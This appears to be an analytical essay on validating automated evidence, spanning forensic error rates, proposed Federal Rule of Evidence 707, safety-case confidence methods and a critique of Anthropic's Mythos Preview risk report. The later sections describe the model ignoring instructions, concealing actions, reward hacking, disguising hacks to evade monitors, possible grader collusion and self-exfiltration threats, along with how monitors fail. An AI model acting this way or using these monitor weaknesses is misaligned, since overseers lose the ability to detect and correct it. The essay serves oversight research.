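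The advisers left out the roughly 735 pairs that the examiners called inconclusive, which gives an error rate of 1 in 66. Counting those pairs as correct answers gives about 1 in 100. A developer faces the same choice if its automated judge can return "unclear".

The design of a test can matter even more. In earlier firearms studies, examiners sorted sets in which every bullet had a matching gun, so they could get some answers by elimination. Their false-match rate was about 1 in 5,000. An automated judge could look similarly accurate if each batch of test transcripts contained exactly one planted failure and the judge had that information.

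The Justice Department rejected the advisers' recommendations on admissibility when they appeared, and published a longer reply in 2021. It disputed the advisers' assumption that comparing patterns is a form of measurement. It also denied that only black-box studies with the features they listed could validate a method or establish its error rate, and argued that a court can also consider other research and an examiner's training and experience. But examiners rarely learn the true answer in real cases, so long experience may never reveal their mistakes. Similarly, a developer who has read thousands of an automated judge's verdicts without checking the transcripts may never discover its mistakes.

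Some forensic scientists and statisticians objected for a different reason. Geoffrey Morrison and colleagues (2017) agreed that methods need testing but wanted examiners to stop deciding between "match" and "no match". Ian Evett and colleagues (2017) also wanted examiners to report a likelihood ratio instead. A yes-or-no answer treats a near-perfect resemblance the same as one that barely passes the cutoff.

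For an AI judge that scores transcripts from 1 to 10, the difference can be large. Suppose a calibration set shows the following:

| Judge's score | Share of unsafe transcripts | Share of safe transcripts | Likelihood ratio for "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 40% | 0.1% | 400 |
| 6 to 8 | 20% | 2% | 10 |
| Any score of 6 or more | 60% | 2.1% | 29 |

If 2% of transcripts are unsafe, a transcript that scores 9 or 10 has an 89% chance of being unsafe, and one that scores 6 to 8 has a 17% chance. If both groups are labeled only as "flagged", a flagged transcript has a 37% chance of being unsafe.

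Likelihood ratios still require validation, though. The 400 in the table comes from labelled transcripts, and without them the developer would have to make it up. Supporters of likelihood ratios have a good argument against reducing evidence to two categories, but not against the advisers' demand for data.

The advisers' demand led to more research, including a study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory that found false-match rates below 1% for both bullets and cartridge cases, though again examiners called many comparisons inconclusive. Most courts have kept admitting firearms evidence, sometimes with limits on what the examiner may say. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled that an examiner shouldn't have testified without qualification that bullets came from a particular gun. The evidence may still support a weaker statement, such as that the marks are consistent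 with that gun, so courts can keep using it by narrowing the claim instead of giving the evidence less weight.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on an AI tool, but parties can also offer a tool's output without an expert. The committee's example is a facial recognition result offered by someone who pressed the button but has no idea how the system works. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor whose abstract appears in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), says no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

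In August 2025 the committee published a two-sentence rule to close this gap. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, in the *Texas Law Review*, reproduces the text. Under the first sentence, if a party offers "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, and Rule 702 would apply if a witness gave the same evidence, the court may admit the evidence only if it meets Rule 702's requirements. The second sentence exempts "the output of simple scientific instruments".

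Much of the criticism concerned the definition. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated. The American Association for Justice (AAJ 2026), which represents trial lawyers, doubted that courts would apply the rule only where the committee intended. It noted that the committee's list of simple instruments included a mercury thermometer, which is not a machine, and that a thermometer reading is very different from a Google Maps result.

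Critics also disagreed about whether the rule was too early or too lenient. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative future need. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases. The Washington Legal Foundation feared that the text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A witness quoted in the January hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) wanted standards written for machines, since Rule 702 uses the vocabulary of human experts. The American College of Trial Lawyers, however, endorsed the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows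 Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

In May 2026 the committee prepared a stricter draft. It replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. Under a draft note, courts would consider whether anyone has validated the tool in circumstances similar enough to the case, whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it, and whether its records let someone reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, a court should usually find that its reliability hasn't been shown, but Furman reports that an expert could still show reliability with validation studies.

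Rule 707 is still only a draft. The committee decided to consult technical and legal experts before sending this version out for comment. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee's October 15 meeting in Boston opened with a panel on deepfakes (Brinsa, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, 2026). By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project.

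Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and courts could use its existing exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit. The committee had thought hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to bring in the speaker for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

### Applying the courts' approach to AI safety

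The draft's question about similar circumstances applies directly to AI judges. The judge that flagged 1% of 10,000 transcripts has not been validated in similar circumstances. If the developer then tests it on planted failures, the remaining dispute is whether those are similar enough to real ones. Advance notice is also useful because it stops a developer from quietly dropping judges that return bad results.

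An AI judge is also easier to question than the committee's worry about cross-examination suggests. A reviewer with access can run it again on the same transcript, change one detail, or insert a known failure. The reviewer can also try 10,000 versions of a question, which would be impractical with a human witness. These experiments are more useful than asking the judge for its reasons, because its explanation of a verdict may be wrong.

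Courts exclude some evidence to protect untrained juries, but this reason is weaker in a safety review, where the readers are often specialists who can understand an error rate or an interval. If a board might overrate the automated judge's result, the developer can leave it out of the summary and still give it to technical reviewers, whereas a jury must not consider excluded evidence at all.

A trial also has an opposing party with a strong reason to find flaws in the evidence and legal powers to demand documents. Nobody automatically has that role when a developer assesses its own model. The developer chooses the tools, runs them and often decides whether they are good enough. An outside evaluator could do part of the opposing party's job, but only with access to the automated judge's instructions, the transcripts and the results the developer left out. Without such an evaluator, the approach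 in *Daubert* of admitting shaky evidence and letting the other side attack it is much harder to justify.

Excluding evidence also has different consequences in court and in a safety review. When a court excludes the prosecution's evidence in a criminal trial, the defendant benefits, because the prosecution has to prove guilt. In a safety review, the effect depends on who has the burden of proof. Discarding an automated judge's "safe" verdict makes release harder if the developer must first prove that the model is safe, while discarding an unvalidated warning makes release easier if the model will be released unless somebody proves it dangerous. A court must also usually decide on the evidence the parties present, whereas a developer can postpone the decision for three days and have people label 300 transcripts.

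## How safety cases admit and weigh evidence

The people who write and review a safety case need their own test for evidence, because no court decides what a developer may put in it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes one for engineered systems in general. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an argument that an AI system is too weak to help anyone carry out serious cyberattacks. Anyone using the method first checks the argument's logic, then looks for specific doubts, and only then puts numbers on how confident people should be.

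### Where a judge's result enters the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby arrange a safety case as a tree. The main claim is at the top, for example that releasing a model poses no unacceptable risk. Smaller claims support it, evidence supports the smallest claims, and at every step an argument explains why the support is sufficient. They want the steps between claims to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. This usually requires an extra premise, or side claim. If a developer argues that a model is safe because it passed tests for five kinds of failure, the side claim is that no other kind of failure matters.

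A judge's result enters at the bottom of the tree in two steps, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. The first step leads to an undisputed claim about the measurement, such as that the judge flagged 100 of 10,000 transcripts. The second leads to a claim useful for safety, such as that the model fails at most 2% of the time. This step needs a side claim that the judge catches at least 60% of failures, allowing for sampling error. If nobody has validated the judge, no evidence supports the side claim. A safety case that goes straight from the 100 flags to the 2% claim omits the side claim, and reviewers may never think to ask about it.

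### A threshold for evidence

Evidence makes a claim more or less probable, but deductive logic needs premises that are simply true. Assurance 2.0 gets from one to the other by having experts weigh the evidence. If it is weighty enough, everyone treats the claim as true in the logic above. Barrett and colleagues describe two measures of weight, named after the philosopher Ellery Eells and the economist John Maynard Keynes. For a claim C and evidence E, they are

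Eells: P(C given E) − P(C)

Keynes: log [ P(C given E) / P(C) ]

Both compare the claim's probability before and after the evidence, because a claim that is probable after a test may already have been probable before it.

Suppose a developer thinks the 2% claim has a 50% chance of being true, and decides in advance that evidence must raise this by at least 30 percentage points. The claim then has to reach 80%, which takes a likelihood ratio of 4:

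| Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim | Eells | Keynes (natural log) | Treatment in the logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.17 | 0.29 | Unsupported |
| 3.9 | 79.6% | 0.296 | 0.465 | Unsupported |
| 4.1 | 80.4% | 0.304 | 0.475 | True |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.49 | 0.68 | True |

The rule discards evidence below the threshold and gives full weight to evidence above it, so a claim with a 20% chance of being false counts as much as one with a 1% chance.

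Barrett and colleagues found no recommended threshold in Assurance 2.0, presumably because the threshold should depend on how dangerous the system is. That is reasonable, but a developer who sets the threshold after seeing the judge's results can set it just low enough for the judge to pass. If the claim already has an 80% chance of being true, even an excellent test would fail a threshold that requires a 30-point increase, because the probability can rise by at most 20 points. I. J. Good's measure, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the starting probability.

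One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples from 2020 is very close to the case of an unvalidated judge. A team has thoroughly checked its test oracle, which decides whether a program's output is correct, but it did so on the previous version of the system, and the requirements have since changed slightly. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence for the oracle has zero weight unless the team knows more about the oracle and the changes.

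Zero seems too harsh for the oracle as a whole. An oracle that worked on the last version is more likely to work on this one than an oracle that nobody has ever checked, so the likelihood ratio should be above 1. Zero fits the evidence about the changed requirements better. A developer could split a judge's old validation results in the same way, keeping those for the kinds of failure that the older model also produced.

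### An unknown error rate as a defeater

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it holds, undermines part of a safety case. Barrett and colleagues distinguish doubts that contradict a claim, doubts about the quality of the evidence, and doubts about the inference from the evidence to the claim. "The judge's error rate is unknown" is a doubt about the inference. Without that rate, the 100 flags don't establish that the model fails at most 2% of the time, but the flags are real and the doubt gives no reason to think that the model fails more often.

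In Assurance 2.0, an open doubt of this kind leaves the claim unsupported, along with every claim above it, all the way to the top. The method therefore discards an unvalidated judge's result by default, and the developer has to do something to get it back. Testing the judge on 50 known failures could end in several ways:

| What the developer learns | Status of the doubt | What happens to the judge's result |
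|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it runs no test | Open | It supports nothing |
| The judge catches 40 of the 50 | Refuted | It supports the 2% claim |
| The judge catches 40, but 10 of the 10,000 transcripts are in a language the test didn't cover | Residual | It supports the claim, and somebody accepts the remaining risk |
| The judge catches 15 | Sustained | The developer removes it or makes a weaker claim |

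As before, 40 catches are enough to support the 2% claim if the known failures resemble the new model's. With 15 catches, the judge's sensitivity is at most about 45%, which is too low to support the claim even before allowing for sampling error in the flags.

The third row works because the doubt has a limit. Even if all 10 transcripts in the other language are failures, they add only 0.1 percentage points, raising the highest plausible failure rate from 1.8% to 1.9%. In a cybersecurity example from Barrett and colleagues, people might doubt how quickly monitoring would detect a new kind of attack. If they consider that doubt minor, they set it aside, weigh only the evidence that monitoring detects attacks at all, and separately decide whether to accept the risk of late detection. A developer shouldn't treat a completely unknown sensitivity this way, because judging a doubt to be minor requires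 some idea of how much harm it could do.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a doubt should raise confidence in a claim above its earlier level or only restore it. The answer seems to depend on whether the reviewer had already allowed for the doubt. A reviewer who had discounted the judge's result to a likelihood ratio of 2 because nobody had tested the judge should raise that ratio if the judge then does well in a test, but one who had taken the result at face value should not.

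Developers are poorly placed to think of doubts about a safety case, since they are building it for their own system. Barrett and colleagues therefore want challengers to look for flaws, drawn first from the team, then from elsewhere in the company, and finally from outside it. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

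### Carrying degrees of confidence upward

Treating probable claims as true can hide how much doubt has accumulated. If a safety case needs ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only 11%. Yet each would pass the threshold in the earlier example, and under that logic the main claim would then count as true.

Assurance 2.0 deals with this in its numerical stage. Barrett and colleagues tried two simple methods on part of the cyberattack argument, the claim that people would detect a new kind of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. One method multiplies the probabilities of all the premises. The other adds up the chances that each premise is false and subtracts the total from 1, which gives a lower limit that holds even if the premises are correlated. With made-up probabilities for the seven premises, multiplying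 gave 20% and the lower limit was 0. To reach 95% by either method, each premise would need a probability of about 99.3%, far above the 91% that a claim reaches when a judge's report raises it from 50%.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use. They explain in their 2025 report that the calculated confidence keeps falling as an argument grows, almost regardless of its content. Their new method accounts for why a claim has several supports, so confidence can rise when an argument combines two tests that address the same worry in different ways.

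For a single piece of evidence, the new method multiplies the probability of the useful claim, given the measurement, by confidence in the side claim. Suppose reviewers are 70% confident that the judge catches at least 60% of failures, and would be 97% confident in the 2% claim if it does. Their confidence in the 2% claim is then 68%, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about the judge. This figure is conservative because the claim could still be true if the judge catches fewer failures. Bloomfield and Rushby (2026), in a revision of the report from March, keep logic and the search for doubts as the main tests of a safety case, but see numbers as useful for decisions such as whether more evidence is worth gathering.

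Other methods can represent more complicated arguments. In a Bayesian network, arrows connect claims that depend on each other, and a table for each claim gives its probability for every combination of true and false values of the claims that feed into it. If two tests use the same judge, both can depend on a single node for whether the judge works. Dempster–Shafer theory, the source of Shafer's discounting, can propagate "don't know" to the main claim alongside belief and disbelief.

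### The case against the numbers

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 numerical techniques for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related approach, and one used a weighted average. Graydon and Holloway tried to make each technique give an implausible answer by changing its inventors' examples, and succeeded with nine.

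Graydon and Holloway give the example of an argument that engineers had dealt with all 21 of a system's hazards. The technique rated support for this claim at 0.801 out of 1. Replacing good evidence about one hazard with bad evidence lowered the rating only to 0.765. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and the rating fell to 0.079. Similarly, a developer that averages results over many kinds of test scenario could hide its judge's failure on one kind by splitting the others more finely.

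With another technique, reducing confidence that the hazard analysis was complete from 85% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 89% to 86%. A third technique used a questionnaire that asked whether information existed about the competence of the people who compiled a list of hazards. The answer would have been "yes" even if that information showed they were incompetent. A checklist for AI judges would have the same flaw if it asked whether anyone had tested the judge, but not how well the judge performed.

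These examples show that the techniques can go badly wrong, but not how often they do. Graydon and Holloway accept this and argue that the inventors should have to show that their techniques work. For the 12 techniques, they found only one experiment, with 31 students, and one survey, of 21 safety experts. Bloomfield and Rushby show that their new method avoids the known counterexamples, which is useful, but it could still give wrong answers. Graydon and Holloway suggest better tests, such as whether different people get similar results with the same technique, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

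Practitioners are sceptical as well. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had negative views of numerical methods, five had no clear opinion, and one was positive, having used Bayesian networks with experts who could supply the probabilities. Some of the others doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to one number. The group is small, and its opinions don't show how accurate the methods are. Verbal estimates can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of officials who interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

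Graydon and Holloway's most damaging objection for AI safety is that there is no trustworthy source for the numbers these methods need. Barrett and colleagues tried to get them from a language model. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o mini play experts such as economists and futurists, who estimated how likely each doubt about the cyberattack argument was to hold and could revise their estimates after seeing the others'. The panel put the chance that models scheme and get around fine-tuning at 19%, and the chance that each of the other seven doubts holds at between 62% and 73%.

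Those estimates are also automated evidence and need validation as much as any judge's verdict. The panel was better calibrated than human forecasters on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, but forecasting an event is very different from judging whether a safety argument has a flaw. Its answers also varied little between runs, which shows that the method is repeatable, but fifty copies of one model can all make the same mistake.

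### When a second line of evidence helps

A safety case can support one claim with two separate lines of evidence, or legs, so that one may hold if the other fails. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models an expert deciding whether a software system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The first leg is a long series of tests in which an oracle reports no failures. The second is a check that the software meets its specification. The oracle may be faulty and the specification may be wrong. The model cautiously assumes that a faulty oracle never reports a failure and that any system passes a check against a wrong specification.

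In Littlewood and Wright's most encouraging example, either leg alone leaves a 12% chance that the claim is false, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts, as if they were independent, would have given 1.4%. Even the 4.5% depends on the expert's favourable assumption that the oracle is less likely to be faulty if the specification is wrong (29%) than if it is right (62%), so the legs tend not to fail together. Reversing that link, while keeping the overall chance of each fault the same, raises the doubt to about 9%. In another of their examples, where the two faults tend to occur together, testing alone leaves a doubt of 7.4%, and adding the second leg reduces it only to 6.2%.

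Good results can even lower confidence. In one example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce an expert's confidence in the claim from 99.6% to 66.8%. The expert had expected even an acceptable system to fail about seven times in that many tests, so the perfect record raises the expert's probability that the oracle is faulty from under 1% to 47%. The expert also associates a faulty oracle with a wrong specification, and a wrong specification with a worse system, so confidence in the system falls too.

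An AI judge that flags nothing should raise the same suspicion. Suppose a working judge mistakenly flags 0.1% of safe transcripts, and there is a 5% chance that a software error stops it from flagging anything. On 10,000 safe transcripts, a working judge would raise about 10 false alarms, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of raising none. A few false alarms would be more reassuring than none, because they would show that the judge can flag transcripts. If it returns no flags, it is almost certainly broken, and the developer has learned nothing about the model.

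Adding a second leg can also reduce the confidence gained from the first. In one example, successful tests raise confidence from 80% to 99.96%, and a successful check against the specification would raise it to 96.6% by itself. With both, confidence is 96.7%, lower than with the tests alone. The expert thinks that perfect software is rare and that a correct specification would expose almost any imperfection. A pass is therefore about 100 times more likely if the specification is wrong than if it is correct, so passing casts doubt on the specification and weakens the whole argument. Littlewood and Wright say that some of the beliefs in this example may be unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts ever reach such a result. The example is a poor reason to avoid a second test, but a developer should work out beforehand whether a good result would point to a safe model or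 to a faulty tool.

### Weighted scores and human review

Clegg and colleagues, at the University of York, combine several AI opinions into one score in their hypothetical system for assessing patients before surgery. One AI agent plays the anaesthetist and writes a summary of the patient's risks. Others play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write their own. A judge then compares the anaesthetist's summary with each specialist's:

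| What the judge scores | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share of the specialist's risks that the anaesthetist also lists | 30% |
| Critical items that the anaesthetist must not miss | 30% |
| Correct and specific statements | 20% |
| Agreement on which risks matter most | 10% |
| Agreement on what to do | 10% |

The result is a total out of 100. If the anaesthetist misses a major critical item, the total can't exceed 69, and a person reviews the case.

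The weights contribute little to safety. Suppose the specialist lists ten risks and the anaesthetist's summary omits only one major critical item. The first score is 0.9 and the second can be as high as 0.4, which gives a weighted total of 79, classed as medium agreement. Only the separate cap lowers the total to 69 and triggers human review.

The weights and the cap don't help if both agents miss the same risk. Clegg and colleagues give the example of bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave a patient's lungs sensitive to oxygen for years. Oxygen levels that are routine under anaesthetic can then cause severe and sometimes fatal lung damage. If neither agent finds the drug in the patient's record, their summaries can still match and the total can be 100, so nobody looks further.

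Clegg and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They question scores based on vague instructions, such as to "penalise" inaccuracies without saying by how much, and they want a developer to justify every weight. They also found that the model described one score as a simple fraction but left the formula out of the prompt it wrote for the judge. They would prefer ordinary code to do such calculations. That would make the arithmetic reliable, but the code would still depend on the judge to recognise that "SpO2" and "arterial oxygen saturation" mean the same thing.

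They don't report how often the system makes mistakes because that depends on the model, but this is a reason to measure the errors again for each model. Without those measurements, the objections to unvalidated scores apply to the weights too. As with the quality scales in medical reviews, a total of 85 could reflect many combinations of flaws, and nobody has shown that patients with higher totals are safer.

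Human review when the agents disagree is easier to justify, because it uses the score only to decide where a person should look. But clinicians would also need to check a random sample of high-scoring cases, just as a developer can sample the transcripts that its judge didn't flag. They would have to read the patients' full records, because a risk that both agents missed won't appear in either summary.

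## How developers' reports treat automated evidence

In April 2026 Anthropic judged the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions by its model Claude Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Much of the evidence came from other Claude models, which graded test transcripts and monitored Mythos Preview during its training and its work inside the company. Anthropic measured how well some of these tools performed, admitted that it hadn't measured others, and used nearly all of them in some way in its argument.

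### Five uses of an automated result

A developer can take an automated result at face value, correct it with a measured error rate, discount it in words without saying by how much, use it only to choose what a person should read, or leave it out. Anthropic's evidence on Mythos Preview includes examples of four of these:

| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| Face value | Dishonesty or concealment in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's outputs |
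| Corrected with an error rate | None |
| Discounted in words | A check of the training tasks, whose effectiveness nobody measured |
| Lead for human review | Monitors that pick out about 50 transcripts a week for researchers |
| Left out | New audit tools that should make tests more realistic |

The first figure concerns what Mythos Preview did when it ran into technical obstacles. It occasionally ignored instructions in order to get around them. It was usually open about this, but in rare cases it was dishonest or made its actions harder to notice. The 0.0002% covers only cases that the monitoring detected, so the true rate could be higher.

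A simple correction would divide that figure, 0.0002%, by the share of such cases that the monitoring catches. In a small test, Anthropic mixed five transcripts from a practice attack into a day's traffic, and the second stage of its monitoring, which decides what researchers see, picked out four. The 95% interval for the share caught runs from 28% to 99%, and even dividing by 28% raises the figure only to 0.0007%. The bigger doubt is whether real concealment resembles those five transcripts. If the monitoring catches only one subtle case in 100, the true rate is 0.02%, or one output in 5,000.

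The first stage of the monitoring flags about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. Anthropic lists this figure next to the detection rates with the note "lower is better", so it evidently regards most of the flags as false alarms. That is probably right, but a developer can't use the 1% as the false positive rate in the Rogan–Gladen correction. The formula would subtract the flagged share from itself and give an estimated failure rate of zero, however many failures there were.

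Anthropic largely ignores the new audit tools because it hasn't quantified how much realism they add. But it gives some credit to the classifiers and sandboxes that restrict its most autonomous AI agents, although nobody tested them against the dangers in the report and Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of them. Part of this difference is justified, because a safeguard can reduce risk even if nobody knows by how much, while a test result reduces uncertainty only for someone who knows something about the test's errors.

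### Checks on the training tasks

Mythos Preview learned partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. If a task is flawed, the model may learn to exploit the scoring instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic checks the tasks for such flaws before training starts. It hasn't quantified how effective the check is, but it has found and fixed numerous problems, and it knows that some bad tasks got through.

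Fixing those tasks surely helped. What the check says about the remaining tasks depends on its sensitivity, since

flaws remaining = flaws found × (1 − sensitivity) / sensitivity

If the check found 60 flawed tasks and catches 90% of such tasks, it missed about seven. If it catches only 50%, it missed another 60. A long list of fixed problems could come from a thorough check or from a very flawed set of tasks. Anthropic calls the check "an additional layer of protection", which is a fair description of the safeguard but gives little information about how many flawed tasks remained in training.

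In a separate check, an early version of Mythos Preview scored each task from 0 to 100 for whether it might teach a model to seek power. No task scored above 18. People reviewed every task that scored above 5, along with the 0.3% the model failed to score, and found nothing concerning. Anthropic accepted the scores of 5 or less without a similar review.

Anthropic does not report testing this check on tasks built to encourage power-seeking, so low scores could mean either that the tasks are harmless or that the grader gives almost everything a low score. Mixing a few such tasks in with the real ones would have shown whether the grader could recognise them. The grader was also an early version of the model whose training was in question. Anthropic's other support for the result is that it matches what its staff already understood about the tasks.

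### What 90% detection during training means

Anthropic also monitors training, and it tested this monitoring on known reward hacks. The monitoring detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them as a severe issue. It also detected every one of several datasets that earlier research had shown could make a model misbehave more broadly. Anthropic first reported that it had run the monitoring on these examples, then revised the report to say that it had run "a key component" of the monitoring. The full system could do better than that component if its other parts catch more hacks, or worse if a later step drops some of the flags.

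Anthropic doesn't give the number of hacks it tested, but it lists at least five misses, which suggests a total of about 50 or more. If the monitoring detected 45 of 50, the 95% interval for its detection rate would be 78% to 97%.

This 90% is a share of the kinds of reward hack, not of the transcripts that contain them. A model that learns a hack may repeat it thousands of times, so the monitoring can miss most instances and still expose the problem. Monitoring that catches 5% of instances would flag about 100 of 2,000 transcripts containing the same hack, but would have only a 5% chance of catching a dangerous act that happens once. Anthropic acknowledges that its training monitors may not reliably catch rare incidents like the worst ones from Mythos Preview's early use.

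Anthropic then made the test harder by having Mythos Preview disguise the hacks. Every hack still counted as a severe issue after one attempt to disguise it, but about 40% no longer did after many attempts with feedback from the monitor. Anthropic concluded that its monitoring gives strong but imperfect visibility into reward hacking. It considers the test with feedback unrealistic because a model in training doesn't get that kind of feedback.

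### Monitors that catch from none to all of the test cases

Once staff started using Mythos Preview, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, monitored much of its work after the fact. Anthropic tested the main monitor on many sets of transcripts, with very different results:

| Test set | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Tests in which Mythos Preview completed a hidden side task (69 transcripts) | 93% |
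| MonitorBench Hard, a benchmark for monitors | 87% |
| Two harder versions of that benchmark | 63% and 32% |
| Internal transcripts with reckless behaviour or a security risk | 5 of 7 |
| The best attack devised by a METR staff member | About 0% |

An average of these figures would be meaningless because it would depend on how many test sets of each kind Anthropic happened to include. The seven internal transcripts are probably the most relevant to everyday misbehaviour, but there are so few that the 95% interval runs from 29% to 96%.

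The 0% is more worrying in principle. Anthropic responds that Mythos Preview doesn't know the monitor's worst weaknesses, didn't name them when asked to guess, and probably couldn't find them without feedback. If a misaligned model would use such a weakness with probability k, and the monitor otherwise catches 90% of attacks, its overall sensitivity is 90% × (1 − k). A k of 10% lowers it to 81%, and a k of 50% to 45%. Anthropic has data for the 90%, but its case for a low k rests mostly on argument. It accepts that its defences rely "to a significant extent on security by obscurity", so they would work less well if somebody had planted the details in the model's training data.

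Anthropic also expects a misaligned model to attack more than once, which would give the monitors several chances to catch it. It supports this with a calculation that assumes the model decides independently at each good opportunity. Even at the attack rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, the model attacks exactly once only about 37% of the time, and otherwise attacks at least twice or not at all.

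That is correct, but it doesn't show that a model that attacks once will probably attack again, because the 63% includes the 37% of cases with no attack. Among models that attack at least once, only about 42% attack again, and fewer do if the attack rate is lower. If the monitors independently catch each attack with a probability of 70%, about 20% of the models that attack would never be caught, compared with 30% if each attacked exactly once. Repeated attacks therefore help the monitors a little, unless the model has found a weakness that works every time.

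The monitors' flags also have to reach a person. The second stage removes 95% of the main monitor's flags, and a researcher sees about 30 summaries a week from the rest. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but neither reached the researchers, probably because the second stage concentrates on more dangerous behaviour. The monitoring did surface several of the most important dangerous actions during the model's use, and some dishonesty that nobody had noticed. This is good evidence that it works on blatant cases. The detection rates in the table apply only to the first stage, so the rate for the whole process must be lower unless the second stage passes on every true case.

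### When Claude grades Claude

Claude models graded, monitored and scored Mythos Preview throughout its training and testing. Such graders could favour answers from their own model family, and could in theory collude by deliberately hiding another model's misbehaviour. Anthropic thinks collusion is unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the most important settings and found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering with scores.

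They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts at random, by searching for particular text, or in other ways that didn't depend on a model's scores, so that the review could find failures the graders had missed.

The review was big enough to catch a grader that errs often, but not one that errs rarely. Suppose researchers spent 30 hours on it, at five minutes per transcript, and drew a third of the transcripts at random. That would give a random sample of 120. If the grader had missed a failure in 1% of all transcripts, there is a 30% chance that the sample would include none of them. Even if the sample contained no missed failures, the true rate could be as high as 2.5%. A grader that covers up only the most serious cases, perhaps one transcript in 10,000, would almost certainly pass.

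Anthropic tested Mythos Preview as a monitor in situations where a misaligned model might want to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Anthropic saw nothing concerning. However, it ran only a few of these tests, considers them probably not very realistic, and relied mostly on Opus 4.6 to grade them. Using Opus 4.6 avoids having Mythos Preview judge its own loyalty, but the two models may still share blind spots, as even models from different companies often do.

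### Keeping monitors out of training

A monitor's measured sensitivity can stop being accurate if a developer trains a model against the monitor. Suppose a monitor detects 90 of 100 kinds of misbehaviour, and training removes all 90. The model now misbehaves in only ten ways, which is an improvement, but the monitor can't detect any of them. Its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to zero, so a lack of alerts is no longer evidence about the model's behaviour.

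Anthropic doesn't directly train its models against its training monitors, its audits or the monitors that watch deployed models. It compares this to the machine learning practice of keeping separate data for training, tuning and testing a model. When a monitor finds a problem, staff build a simple test that recreates it and adjust their fix until the model passes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. The monitors can then serve as a fresh check on the result.

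This separation isn't perfect, and Anthropic acknowledges that the monitors' findings influence training indirectly. If a developer keeps changing a model until the monitors find nothing, the model may still have faults they can't detect, even if the developer never trained on their verdicts. This risk grows with each round of changes. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added training tasks that penalise the reckless behaviour its staff had seen in early use, and says it developed these tasks without checking them against any of its evaluations.

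A technical error also weakened the separation by letting the code that assigned rewards read the model's private reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes. The rewards may therefore have affected that reasoning, which the monitors rely on. In one set of tests, the share of hidden tasks that a model completed unnoticed while reasoning at length rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error had a significant effect on the model's reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the comparison with those models can't show whether it did.

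### From "weak" and "moderate" to "very low"

Anthropic divides its overall case into two parts. It has moderate confidence that Mythos Preview wouldn't attempt any of six kinds of dangerous action, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company. It also thinks its monitoring would probably produce evidence of most such attempts. For each kind of action, it lists several factors that reduce the risk and rates how much each one contributes. Of the 21 ratings, 11 are "moderate", 10 are "weak" and none is "strong".

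These ratings can still imply a very low risk, because several modest reductions multiply. Anthropic gives no numbers for these reductions, but if a moderate factor cut a risk to a fifth and a weak one cut it in half, the three moderate factors it lists against hidden flaws in code would cut that risk to 1/125 of its original size. The one moderate and three weak factors against a model secretly running copies of itself inside the company would cut that risk to 1/40. Multiplying is justified only if the factors would fail for unrelated reasons.

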